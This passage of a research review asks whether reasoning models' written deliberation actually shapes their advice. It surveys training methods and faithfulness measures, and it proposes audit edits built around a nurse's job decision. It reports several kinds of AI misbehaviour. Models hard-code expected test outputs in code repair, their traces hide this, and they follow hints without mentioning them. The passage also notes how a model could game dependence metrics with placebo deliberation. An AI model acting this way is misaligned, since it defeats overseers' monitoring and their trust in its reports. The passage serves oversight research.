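Rechecking an answer has a similar problem. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models' reflections mostly confirm the answer the model has already reached and improve accuracy only slightly. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checks after a first answer mostly repeat earlier reasoning. A check that confirms an answer may still be able to catch errors, so the auditor would have to test it on an answer that contains one.

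### What happens when only the answer earns a reward

A developer could leave the deliberation out of the reward. Many reasoning models learn largely this way, from rewards for correct final answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that such rewards favour traces that help produce correct answers but don't require the trace to be a valid derivation of the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty cite a finding that this kind of training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. The finding comes from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026). Adding reinforcement learning after models had learned from example responses lowered the faithfulness score from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B.

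The finding is narrower than it sounds. The researchers inserted a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of each trace and let the model continue. To pass, a model had to explain every change of position, with or without the insertion, and the insertion had to change either the position taken in its reasoning or its answer. Across the 12 models in the main study, most failures were unexplained changes of position rather than cases where the insertion had no influence. A model also fails if it openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer, so part of the drop could reflect better resistance to bad arguments. When MiMo went straight to reinforcement learning without the example responses, its score hardly changed (59.3% before, 58.7% after).

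Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured dependence on the trace more directly. They cut each trace after every token and calculated how far the probability of the model's answer was from its probability after the full trace. The average of these distances is 0 if the trace has no effect. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks, and the average fell on 19. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the trained model hardly depended on its trace, training it to answer without one worked about as well.

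This contradicts Basu and Chakraborty's claim that reinforcement learning makes reasoning steps matter. More likely, a model comes to depend on its trace when the task is hard to learn without one. If the assistant can earn a good rating by recommending a trial period to everyone, rewarding only the advice gives it no incentive to use its deliberation.

Training can also make a trace reveal more about what influenced an answer without giving the trace more influence over that answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards for correct answers and found that a monitor often became better at detecting from the trace when a hint had influenced the answer. They attribute the improvement mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to stronger causal reliance on the trace.

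### Blocking the direct path during training

Jia and colleagues tried to make models depend on their traces without changing the reward. The model writes responses and receives rewards as usual. Their method intervenes afterwards, when the training software processes each response again to work out how to adjust the model.

In the simplest version, called the update mask, the tokens of the answer can't draw on the tokens of the prompt. The mask sets the attention score of each link from answer to prompt to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero. The update therefore can't strengthen a tendency to go straight from "permanent job, risky offer" to "trial period". Another version, CoT Gradient, leaves all the links in place but lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the update.

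They tested the methods on three kinds of task:

- In arithmetic with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time, ordinary training taught a small model to follow the guess, usually without mentioning it. All four versions of the method made mentions much more common. With CoT Gradient, the model also got more answers right when the guess was wrong.
- In code repair, models learned to pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. Ordinary training produced traces that almost never revealed this. Three of the four versions made the traces reveal it much more often, but the models still cheated.
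- In harder mathematics, training included no hints, and the researchers added wrong ones afterwards. CoT Gradient didn't stop the model from following them, but the hint appeared in about 90% of the traces where it did.

In the arithmetic task, the researchers also changed the professor's guess in either the prompt or the trace. After ordinary training, the answer responded increasingly to the guess in the prompt. With three of the four versions, it responded about as much or more to the guess in the trace, so the methods did more than add mentions of the guess.

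Blocking the answer's direct links to the prompt doesn't guarantee that the prompt influences the advice through the written reasons. The activations at the trace's tokens can still contain information from the prompt, and the answer can use those activations. Information about the nurse's savings could therefore reach the advice without appearing in the trace's words, much as models store intermediate results over filler dots. An auditor would still need to edit the text to see whether its content affects the advice.

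### Rewarding traces that predict the model's behaviour

In counterfactual simulation training, Hase and Potts reward a trace if it helps another model predict what the first model will do in a related case. For example, a good trace cites a professor's opinion as the reason the model switched its answer only when that opinion caused the switch, and never omits it when it did. When a trace fails, the model rewrites it to state the influence, and the rewritten version becomes a training example.

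This raised a monitor's score for detecting the influence of such cues by 35 points. Prediction improved by only 2 points for more general changes to the question. The method teaches a model to report what influences it, but doesn't teach it to depend on its deliberation. Hase and Potts acknowledge that a trained model may defer to professors as much as before.

### What would replace the correct answer

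Jia and colleagues rewarded correct numbers and code that passed tests. For these methods to work on advice, something else has to replace that check. In the nurse's case, raters could score only the final reply, without seeing the deliberation, so that a careful-looking trace isn't rewarded by itself. The developer could also write down in advance how the reply should respond to changes in the message, and reward replies that match. For example, the reply should move towards accepting when the savings in the message rise to eighteen months, and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes.

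Counterfactual simulation is easier to adapt because it compares the prediction with the model's own answer rather than with a correct one. Hase and Potts included questions about ethics, although each had only two options. A reader could use the nurse's deliberation to predict how often the assistant would recommend each option to someone with two months of savings. The developer could then compare the prediction with a batch of real replies.

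An assistant that recommends a trial period to everyone would be perfectly predictable, so the reward should depend on how much the deliberation improves predictions made from the recommendation alone. None of these replacements has been tried on free-form advice.

### A model that obeys every thought in its trace

Training for dependence could make an assistant worse. If it earns a reward whenever an edit to its deliberation changes its advice, it may learn to follow whatever the deliberation contains. When "eighteen months" appears in its deliberation, the assistant should notice that this conflicts with the nurse's message and correct it, but the reward would favour accepting the figure. Assistants also make such mistakes themselves, so the nurse could get bad advice even if nobody tampered with the deliberation. Anyone who could insert text into the deliberation could also control the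 advice.

Some models are already too obedient in this sense. In experiments by Hao and colleagues, two Qwen models dropped a famous item from their lists about as often when the reason was absurd as when it was sensible.

Basu and Chakraborty's training proposal shows how such a reward could go wrong. Their method deletes a random reasoning step and rewards the model if the answer changes. An assistant with two good reasons for a trial period, each sufficient alone, would lose reward because deleting either one wouldn't change its advice. The method would reward an assistant whose advice varies at random, because that advice often changes whichever step the software deletes. They tried the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 problems but didn't measure step necessity after training, so the trial doesn't show whether the method makes answers depend on the steps.

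They also report that models whose answers depended more on their steps were more sycophantic. To measure sycophancy, they showed a model its own reasoning with a wrong answer attached and asked whether it agreed. The correlation was 0.53 across 11 models, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.09), and some of the dependence scores are doubtful because the software probably misread some replies. The theory doesn't clearly predict this result either, since a model that really follows its reasoning should be better at noticing that a wrong answer doesn't fit it.

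The worry about obedience doesn't depend on that correlation, though, because it follows from what the reward pays for. Basu and Chakraborty suggest multiplying their dependence score by the share of wrong answers that the model resists:

DeepSeek-R1: 0.62 × (1 − 0.216) ≈ 0.49

Phi-4-reasoning: 0.71 × (1 − 0.082) ≈ 0.65

Phi-4-reasoning has both the higher dependence and the lower sycophancy, so higher dependence doesn't have to come with more sycophancy. But multiplying the two measures into a single score can obscure a serious weakness. A model with a dependence score of 0.9 that accepts 40% of wrong answers gets 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), which is more than the 0.50 of a model with a dependence score of 0.5 that accepts none. It would be better to report the two numbers separately.

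For advice, the auditor can pair an edit that ought to change the recommendation with edits that ought not to. Suppose the nurse's message says in every condition that her friend will guarantee her salary for a year, and a particular deliberation overlooks this. The auditor can add the point to the deliberation, and separately try two bad edits, letting the assistant continue after each one:

| Edit to the deliberation | Assistant that uses and checks its deliberation | Assistant that obeys it | Assistant that ignores it |
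| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds the guarantee from the message | Recommends accepting more often | Recommends accepting more often | No change |
| Says her savings would last eighteen months | Corrects the figure, no change | Recommends accepting more often | No change |
| Says "I should tell her to accept", with no reason | No change | Recommends accepting more often | No change |

An assistant that responds only to the first edit depends on its deliberation and resists bad reasons. The first edit has to be combined with the other two to show this, because an obedient assistant would also respond to the first, and an assistant that ignores its deliberation wouldn't respond to the others either.

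### Keeping some tests out of training

If a developer used all three edits as rewards, the assistant might learn to pass them without learning to weigh reasons. Yu and colleagues found that adding their measure and a second one to the reward increased dependence on the trace without reducing accuracy. But their measure is high whenever the answer becomes likely only near the end of the trace, so an assistant could raise it by writing a page of placebo deliberation and naming its choice in the last sentence. The second measure makes this harder because it is based on whether another model can work out the answer from the trace after the answer has been removed, without seeing the question.

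The developer should therefore keep some tests out of training, including whole kinds of edit, not just new examples of familiar ones. Hase and Potts trained with six cues and kept six others for testing. They also tried cues that argued against an option, and the improvement did not carry over to them. They would have missed this if they had tested only cues that argued for an option. An assistant trained on altered savings might likewise follow and check figures but ignore a reversed judgement about the friendship.

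An outside auditor can help by writing her own edits and predictions and giving them to the developer only after training ends. If the developer later uses them as rewards, the auditor will need new ones for the next version of the assistant.
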